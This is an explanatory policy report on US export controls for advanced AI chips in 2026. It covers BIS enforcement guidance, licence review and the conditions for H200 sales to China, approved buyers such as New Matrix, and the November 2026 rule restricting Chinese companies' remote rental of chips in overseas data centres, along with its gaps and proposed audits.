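The legal position became even less clear on 12 May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the press release was itself a "rule". This meant the release could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), who describe the finding in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

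On 31 May 2026, BIS responded to sellers' questions with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the 2023 requirement was still in force for part a chips. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement was also still in force for servers and other products containing the chips.

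Critics said the damage was already done. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites Reuters reporting on an anonymous paper that had circulated in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". One unnamed source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through the gap in about a year, but Tolomia describes the true number as uncertain.

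Nvidia replied that the guidance did not change its situation, because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. This implies that Nvidia kept applying the headquarters test to its own customers. It does not show whether server builders and resellers, which choose their own buyers and may not have received such a letter, did the same. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, did not answer Reuters' questions.

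BIS had the better legal argument, since in 2025 it had promised only to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this requirement was not new. But the check works only if the thousands of companies that carry it out understand it, and BIS left them in doubt for a year. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" and the possibility of inadvertent violations.

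The guidance also did little about chips already delivered. "Bona fide" data centre operators could keep using and servicing them until further notice, and Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide". But BIS did refer sellers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig reads this as a possible sign that BIS would look more closely at past sales.

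### Who is liable after a resale

A seller that skips the ownership check risks liability for its own sales. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could enforce the headquarters requirement under strict liability, without having to prove that the seller knew who owned the buyer. If the server builder in the example ships to the Philippine company without a licence, it may be liable even though the Singapore holding company deceived it.

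The builder is much safer legally if it sells to an honest-looking distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the Philippine company. The builder is then liable for a diversion only if it knew what the reseller planned. The strictest duty therefore falls on whoever makes the final sale, often a small foreign firm with little to lose.

"Knowledge" does not require certainty, so a maker that keeps supplying a reseller after several of its orders have been diverted would struggle to claim ignorance. But each extra company in the supply chain reduces what the maker learns in the normal course of business, making it less likely to see a red flag.

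Makers can encounter diverted chips again when customers ask for repairs or upgrades. BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer asks for service on an item that probably needed a licence and probably never had one. If someone in Shenzhen asked for repairs to a server sold in Singapore, the maker would have to resolve that red flag before helping. Makers can learn about some resales this way, but only when the user needs their help, after the chips have arrived.

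### Proposals for stronger checks and audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS require a more thorough check in high-risk cases. The seller would collect the buyer's full ownership structure, the names of its directors and large shareholders, its intended use and the location of its facilities. The seller would then check this information with commercial software that searches company filings for links to restricted parties. It would also file a standard form with BIS confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

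They rate the effectiveness of this check as "medium", meaning that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer could still evade it. The ratings are their own judgement and do not rest on tests. The software depends on the quality of its data, and incomplete records can hide a complex ownership structure. The check also happens before export, so it cannot show what the buyer does later. High-risk cases are selected by the red flags that sellers notice, so a buyer skilled enough to raise none would get the ordinary check.

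They rate comparing a buyer's declared use with its business records "low", because a moderately well-resourced buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify the order. They would use this check mainly in countries with little diversion, or together with other checks, and would have local auditors do it because customers can falsify the records they submit.

Checks by sellers also depend on the seller wanting to find the truth. US prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, one of them an executive, had conspired to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors, accredited by BIS, should review whether exporters have checked their customers properly and have not deliberately avoided information about them. An audit might become compulsory once a customer had bought more than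 a set number of chips within 12 months. BIS would compare the audit reports with its licence and shipping records and use software to flag any large customer without a report.

No such accreditation system exists yet. The proposal would let BIS supervise many more sales without hiring inspectors for each one. But Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it relies on exporters to report which customers have crossed the threshold, and that an exporter with something to hide may not. The comparison with shipping records would help little with servers that go straight from Taiwan to the buyer, outside the US filing system. An auditor who reviews only the exporter's files would see the same forged papers that deceived the exporter.

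## How the US government reviews licence applications

When a seller finds that a sale needs a licence, the government decides whether to allow it. The applicant, usually the chip company or server builder, files through BIS's online system and describes the goods, the quantity, the buyer, the known intermediaries and the end use. BIS starts from information the applicant has collected, so its reviewers may believe the same false answers the seller believed unless they check for themselves.

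### From filing to decision

Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, sets out the procedure. BIS has nine days to decide an application itself, return it or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that does not reply is treated as having no objection. BIS can also ask US officials abroad to check the buyer, which pauses the deadline.

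If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. Its chair, who works for Commerce, makes the decision after hearing from the other departments. A department that still objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting pauses.

If BIS plans to refuse an application, it must explain why and give the applicant 20 days to respond. If it approves the sale, it can attach conditions about who may use the chips, where they must stay and what the parties must report. The licence holder must pass the relevant conditions on to the other parties.

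Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had handled 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, taking 38 days on average and refusing about 2 per cent. These figures cover all goods and predate a backlog that one US official described to Reuters as the longest in more than 30 years. The low refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict the review is, because companies rarely apply when they expect to be refused.

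Applicants' expectations depend partly on the review policy attached to each licence requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the facts of each sale with no default answer. When BIS moved some AI chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it predicted that the change would add about 100 applications a year.

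### Which chips the January 2026 rule covers

The change resulted from President Trump's decision to let Nvidia ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25 per cent surcharge. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported the decision.

The rule, as printed in the Federal Register, allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,832, but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

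According to BIS's summary, the chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which would stop companies from designing new chips to fit the limits. The binding text does not include this requirement, but it caps sales to China at half of US sales, so a chip with no US sales would have a quota of zero.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Chips shipped from another country still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau. Tencent can therefore get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shenzhen but not for one in Malaysia, although US officials would probably find the Malaysian site easier to inspect.

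TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. This detour lets an American laboratory test the chips and the US government collect its 25 per cent. It also brings each shipment into the US export filing system.

### Who certifies each condition

The applicant must provide a set of certifications with its application, or promise to provide them before export. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant ones by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require audits or site visits.

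| Condition | Who vouches for it | What BIS could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exports do not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US users | Applicant | Order books and production plans |
| China and Macau receive at most half of what US customers have received | Applicant | Export filings and the applicant's US sales records |
| The chips match their stated specifications | Independent US laboratory | The test results, or a second test |
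| No military user or listed party receives or remotely uses the chips | Applicant, relying largely on the buyer | Company records, intelligence and visits in China |
| The buyer screens its remote users | Buyer, through the applicant | The buyer's customer records |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | Applicant, relying on the buyer | The site itself |

BIS can check part of the supply condition, since order books show delivery dates and American customers have reason to complain if their orders are late. The promise about foundry capacity is harder to check because it depends on what the foundry would otherwise have made. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so Nvidia would have to show that making more H200s for China did not reduce the supply of Blackwells for US customers.

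For the volume cap, the rule's introduction compares total shipments, while its binding text compares total TPP. The result is the same for a single chip model, because every unit has the same TPP. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. BIS can count the exports from its own filings, but it depends on the company's records for the US sales.

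The laboratory test is the easiest condition to verify. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of its links to other chips. It can test a sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time. The test would catch a mislabelled or modified chip. But Nvidia and AMD already publish most of these specifications, and there is more uncertainty about the buyer than about the chip.

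The applicant confirms that the chips are not for a military or weapons-related end use and that no prohibited party will receive them or use them remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that these assurances are very difficult to verify inside China. Buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes commercial and military work hard to separate.

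The customer checks rely even more on the buyer. A Chinese cloud company describes how it screens its users, and the applicant sends that description to BIS. The applicant must also list any intended cloud customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or that have a parent company in one of them. BIS can compare the names with its lists and with intelligence. But the cloud company keeps gaining new customers, and its description does not show whether it follows its own screening procedure.

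Cloud companies must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any end user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud business, from publishing a model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS could easily spot such a breach if it knew which chips the company had used, but usually only the company knows that.

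### What BIS has approved and what has arrived

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of licence information for Nvidia and AMD chips going to China. BIS had approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, while companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about a quarter of the number requested, but BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may still have been pending. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, puts Nvidia's share at almost 580,000, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

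AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr notes that some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. Being on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from the Entity List, does not oblige BIS to refuse a company a licence.

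Far fewer chips had arrived than had been approved, at least at first. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* relayed a Reuters report that about ten companies had licences for up to 75,000 H200s each and that Nvidia had not delivered any. The records that the committee released are also labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Some deliveries followed, but AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) reports that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to July.

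By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). At any plausible price, they would be worth far more than 1 per cent of a quarter's revenue, so probably either most of them arrived after July or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS these chips have already reached their destination country.

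The main obstacle to the purchases was the Chinese government. According to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking them to protect its own chip industry. Beijing also reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, because the chips pass through US territory, a detour that makes US testing possible.

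MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes a Chinese policy of letting a few important model developers buy H200s while pushing for self-sufficiency. Liu, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount*, says Beijing plans these exceptions to its import limits because AI chips are in short supply. The small number of early deliveries is therefore weak evidence of how well the US conditions work. If Beijing relaxed its limits, companies could import large numbers of chips under licences that BIS has already granted.

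### The approved company with an empty office

In November 2026, New York Times reporters visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the US government had cleared to handle H200s. They found an empty grey shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should be (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish translation of their investigation). The building's directory did not list the company. The property management office had no record of it either, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026).

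New Matrix was 17 months old. Two of its main owners also appeared in Chinese corporate records for companies connected to Wise Road and its founder. Commerce had added Wise Road, a private equity firm, to the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, stresses that this is their inference and that no government has confirmed it. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

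Some later accounts, including Mills's, say that Commerce approved sales to New Matrix. The original investigation describes permission to build H200s into servers, which would make the company an intermediary. AiSeek notes that nobody has reported how many chips the company was due to receive. An intermediary still matters to the review because it would hold the chips before the final user did.

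BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. BIS did not explain in its reply why it approved New Matrix. Nvidia said that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology and that China strictly limits H200 imports.

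Case-by-case review lets officials refuse a sale on weaker evidence than a formal bar requires. New Matrix's scant online presence matches one of BIS's own red flags, and reporters found the empty office and the ownership links by checking corporate records and making one visit. The empty office does not prove that New Matrix is a front, since a real business can register one address and work at another. The ownership links might not have barred the company, since BIS has suspended the affiliates rule. Reviewers may have had information that the reporters lacked, but BIS has not said so.

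New Matrix was the second approved company found to have no visible presence at its address. In September the New York Times had reported that the office of the first, Maginfra, was apparently unused, and analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The newspaper also found ownership ties between other approved companies and Chinese military suppliers. Roughly two dozen companies are cleared to buy or handle H200s, so two such cases is a high proportion, although the reporters may have chosen to visit the most suspicious companies.

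### Trusted data centres and the Gulf projects

BIS can vet a data centre outside China once, instead of reviewing each order, under the Data Center Validated End User programme it created in October 2024. The operator tells BIS about its owners, customers, computing capacity, physical and network security, and procedures for following US export rules. It must also accept on-site reviews by US officials. If the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all agree, suppliers can ship to the operator without a separate licence for each sale. Data centres in D:5 countries cannot take part.

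This gives officials more time to examine a site before any chips arrive and reduces delay for honest operators. Officials learn of later changes from the operator's twice-yearly reports. The risk is that a mistake in the initial review applies to every later shipment until officials discover it through a report or a visit.

BIS has used individual licences for large projects in the Gulf. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. These Blackwell chips are well above the limits that apply to sales to China. Commerce described the conditions only as strict security and reporting requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are. In 2023 G42 had told the Financial Times that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American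 partners.

Microsoft has also obtained licences for its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, subject to cybersecurity and national security conditions. An American company that runs its own site can see which machines are there and who is using them. US authorities can punish it at home for breaking its licence, but they have much less power over a Chinese buyer in Beijing.

### The arguments over flexible licensing

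Supporters of flexible licensing argue that officials can separate acceptable buyers from dangerous ones. In San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, Nvidia welcomed H200 sales to "approved commercial customers" and said they would support American jobs. BIS expects its conditions to give it more information about the chips being exported. An approved buyer must disclose at least some of its cloud customers, which a refused applicant has no reason to do. Licences can also change faster than legislation. ArcaMax reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that a House bill to tighten rules on chip licences would limit the President's flexibility.

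Approving some sales rather than refusing them all requires the government to judge reliably what each customer will do, and opponents doubt that it can. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said she had "a ton of concerns" about whether Commerce and Nvidia were doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January also warned that wider access to the chips could strengthen China's military. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call (2026).

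The surcharge gives the government a conflict of interest, since it decides whether a buyer is safe and also earns money from each sale. This makes outside scrutiny more important, though it does not show that revenue has influenced any decision.

BIS normally keeps individual licences confidential. The Export Control Reform Act allows the chairs and senior opposition members of the relevant congressional committees to demand licence information. Congressman Gregory Meeks's office announced that he and Senator Elizabeth Warren had made one such demand. The public learned how many chips BIS had approved for each company only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, chose to publish the records.

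## Renting controlled chips through the cloud

A company that cannot get a licence to import AI chips may still be able to rent them. It opens an account with a data centre in another country, sends its code and data there, and gets back a trained model or a model's answers. Until November 2026, US export rules allowed most such rentals to Chinese companies.

### Why renting was not an export

The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about the rules, that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and adds that BIS treated software similarly. A foreign customer could use a program on an American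 server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

A cloud customer receives the results of calculations but not the machine that performed them. Controlling the machine but not its results is sensible for most controlled goods, but it works badly for AI chips because the chip rules are meant to keep the calculations themselves from Chinese developers.

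Under the headquarters test of 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy H100s, but a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary or directly to the parent in China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the fund manager Stephen Wu as saying that Nvidia chips could sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

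BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. Suppliers rarely know that much about what a cloud provider's customers do, so the warning did not restrict ordinary commercial rental.

### How Chinese developers used overseas data centres

Southeast Asia became the centre of this trade. Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* by the economist Garcia Herrero (2026). The sizes of few deals are public, but the Wall Street Journal described two in 2025. In one, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data and used about 300 rented Nvidia servers, which would normally hold 2,400 chips. In the other, the Shanghai company INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's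 Blackwell chips in Jakarta through the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat.

Larger developers used the same route. In summer 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Neither account gives the number of chips.

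Chinese developers were also looking beyond Asia. Shortly before the new rule, Moonshot was reportedly seeking remote access to chips held by European "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes this as using a legal loophole. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for inference (running finished models for users) but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

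Some rentals happen inside China, where the chips are not supposed to be. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers there with Nvidia's B300 chips. Stan (2026) notes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputes the documents. If the report is right, someone had already broken the shipment rules, and a control on overseas rental would have made no difference.

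Nvidia began limiting overseas rentals before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia required at least 51 per cent of its cloud partners' use to be non-Chinese. A percentage quota limits a provider's dependence on Chinese customers better than it limits the computing power those customers get. If the quota applied to chips, a site with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies.

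### Earlier attempts to control rental

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring US cloud providers, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who owned them. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

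Under the proposal, the government would have learned more about who was renting, but providers would not have needed a licence to serve Chinese customers. The proposal also applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a customer that did not want to give its name could have used a provider in Malaysia or Japan whose only American connection was its chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, instead put conditions on the chip sale. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the company receiving certain shipments had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out their computing power, outside 18 partner countries and territories. If the chips in a shipment had a combined TPP above 253,000,000, equal to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export.

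The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority to control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, as well as the item's export. The 2009 opinion would then no longer decide the issue. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that the bill was still not law in mid-November, when Chinese companies feared that a scandal at Nvidia would increase support for it. Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026) reports that lawmakers were then trying to attach several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

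BIS started work on its own rule after Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3. By August 2026 the agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule attaches a new licence requirement to the chips, in section 744.24 of the EAR, rather than declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced computing items needs a licence if they know the items are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's earlier position without completely overturning it.

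Suppose a data centre company in the Philippines orders 2,000 H100s and tells the seller that its tenants are local banks. Whether the seller needs a licence under this section depends on its knowledge at the time of the transaction. If it has checked its customer and found no red flags, it does not need one. If the data centre has already announced a contract with a large Chinese AI developer, the seller has reason to know about the use and must apply for a licence.

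Suppose that the banks leave after six months and the data centre rents 1,000 of the chips to the Chinese developer. The chips stay where they are, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the data centre must get a licence before it starts the new service. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS can use the definition of an in-country transfer to regulate rental under its existing power over goods, without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act.

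The rule also counts chips in "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked so that they can share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. A provider with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Manila and 400 in Cebu would be over the threshold if the two sites were linked in this way. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

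The usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of US content does not apply, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by building a controlled chip into a foreign machine. BIS will review applications case by case.

The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems. Providers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A licence review can take that long, so even a provider that applied on the first day might not have a licence by the deadline.

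A provider that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so for existing services BIS is relying largely on the provider's need for more chips. A fast-growing data centre company can hardly risk losing its supply from Nvidia, but a company that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the threshold. Newer chips reach it much sooner. For its eight-chip B300 server, Nvidia advertises about 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, or 13,500 trillion for each chip. Multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 54,000. (The 8-bit figure is lower, at about 36,000, and the highest one counts.)

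| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot contract would hold 256 B300s, with a combined TPP of about 13,800,000, so the same deal in a third country would have slightly exceeded the threshold.

Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data centre. It is low compared with the size of data centres. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size at which BIS tells chip sellers to give a data centre extra scrutiny. But the threshold counts only the computing power that goes to companies from Macau and the D:5 countries, so a very large data centre with a few small Chinese customers would be under it.

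The amount looks larger when judged by what a skilled developer can do with it. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model puts training time at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak computing speed as H100s. A company renting 757 H100s could match that in about five months without its provider needing a licence. V3 is old by late-2026 standards, and the leading developers now use far more computing power, so the threshold probably does hinder training at the frontier.

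TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A customer that rents 700 H100s for two years gets twice as much computing as one that rents 1,400 for six months, but only the second exceeds the threshold. The rule therefore hinders developers who need computing quickly more than those who can wait.

Descriptions of the rule also leave some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same site, they use 1,000 between them, but each is well below the threshold of 758. The provider would need to know which reading BIS will apply to tell whether it needs a licence.

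### What a provider can find out about its customers

A cloud provider has one advantage over a chip seller because it keeps dealing with the customer after the sale. It receives regular payments, answers requests for technical help and can see roughly where users log in from. If a customer claims to be a Singaporean software firm but its engineers write only from Hangzhou addresses, the provider can ask why. It can also switch off the service at once, whereas a seller cannot take back a server.

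But the provider has as much trouble as the seller finding out who owns the customer. A newly registered firm with a Singaporean parent and a hidden Chinese backer could pass the rule's ownership check. Users can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and engineers can carry their data to the site, as happened in the Malaysian case.

BIS says that the control covers "direct or indirect" access, so a data centre that rents chips to a reseller must also consider the reseller's customers. But the data centre may have no contract with those customers, and the reseller has a commercial reason to keep their names private. Unless the data centre makes seeing the customer list a condition of the deal, it has to rely on the reseller's assurances about them.

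A provider should be able to add up a customer's use across its own data centres fairly easily, because it has to know who is using which chips to bill them. It is harder to tell when several accounts are serving the same developer. One developer could rent through three firms with different names and directors, and the provider would count their use together only if it discovered the connection.

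The exemption for recommender systems is even harder to check. A modern recommender is a large neural network, and developers train it on the same chips as a language model. Many large customers rent whole servers and load their own software, so the provider sees electricity use and network traffic but not what the software is for. Companies such as Alibaba also have legitimate reasons to run both kinds of system. If one rents 5,000 chips for product recommendations and gradually moves half of them to a language model, the provider may see no sign of the change.

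Avellar and Grunewald rate the line-of-business comparison "low" for chip sellers, and suggest that cloud providers could make it too. It would be even weaker for cloud providers, since an online shop's business records would support its claim whether or not the claim was true.

### Use that the rule does not reach

The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 757 H100s from each of five unrelated providers, 3,785 in all, without any provider needing a licence or knowing about the others. If the developer connected the sites so that they worked as one, they might count as linked, but each provider would still need to find out about the connection.

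Splitting capacity this way slows training, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and connections between distant sites are far slower than those inside a building. It affects inference much less, because each site can run its own copy of the model and serve its own share of the users. BIS intended the rule to cover both training and running advanced models, but a developer that mainly needs inference, as Moonshot reportedly did in Europe, can spread its demand over many small contracts.

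The rule also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. As BIS describes the control, a provider would need a licence to supply a Chinese developer with 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Singapore, but section 744.24 would not stop it from doing so from a data centre in the United States. The identity checks that BIS proposed in 2024 would have complemented the rule by covering American providers.

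This gap is perhaps less serious than the others, because US authorities can demand records from a domestic provider and the large American cloud companies have much to lose from a scandal. But the law is now more lenient when a customer rents chips in the United States than when the same customer rents the same chips abroad, even though its purpose is to protect American technology.

### Auditing the capacity that providers allocate

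Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which an outsider checks how much computing capacity a cloud provider has allocated to each customer. They classify the method as new to export control but possible with existing technology, and rate its effectiveness as medium.

An audit for section 744.24 could start with the number and type of chips at a site. The auditor would compare that total with the provider's allocation logs, contracts and invoices, and work out how many chips went to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. For example, the logs for a site with 2,000 H100s might show 600 allocated to a Chinese developer, 900 to a reseller in Singapore and 500 to local firms. The 600 are under the threshold. But if the reseller's records show that 200 of its 900 went to a second Chinese company, the total is 800, and the provider needs a licence on the stricter reading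 of the rule.

The records would be hard to falsify completely because several of them describe the same chips. A provider that hid a large tenant would have to explain why hundreds of servers were drawing full power while its logs listed them as idle. An auditor would have less success detecting a tenant that used a false identity, because the logs would accurately show how many chips the front company had rented, leaving no discrepancy to find. The logs also would not show whether those chips were training a language model or running a product recommendation system.

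Audits could also help detect capacity split between providers, but only if somebody combined the results. BIS could add up each customer's rentals across the reports it received and look for companies that stayed just under the threshold at several sites. That would require providers below the threshold to take part, and the rule gives them little reason to. Providers would also have to show outsiders their customer lists and prices, which is why Avellar and Grunewald classify the method as relatively invasive.

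### Objections and the dispute over past deployments

BIS argues that the control is a "logical extension" of the existing rules. A Chinese company already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips abroad, and the government sees little sense in letting the same company use them remotely without one. BIS also said in its announcement that advances in cloud computing had made such access increasingly possible.

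Much of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to impose the rule without prior notice and comment. The rule is already in force, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for them to raise.

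BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to answer providers' questions, review their applications and investigate violations, so it will have to resolve any ambiguity in the text.

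Compliance will be new work for many providers. A data centre in Malaysia or Japan that has never applied for a US export licence must now investigate who owns its tenants and keep a running total of the computing power it sells to Chinese companies. Wang (2026) anticipated this burden in August in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. The burden falls first on honest providers, because dishonest ones can leave out the tenants the rules are meant to catch.

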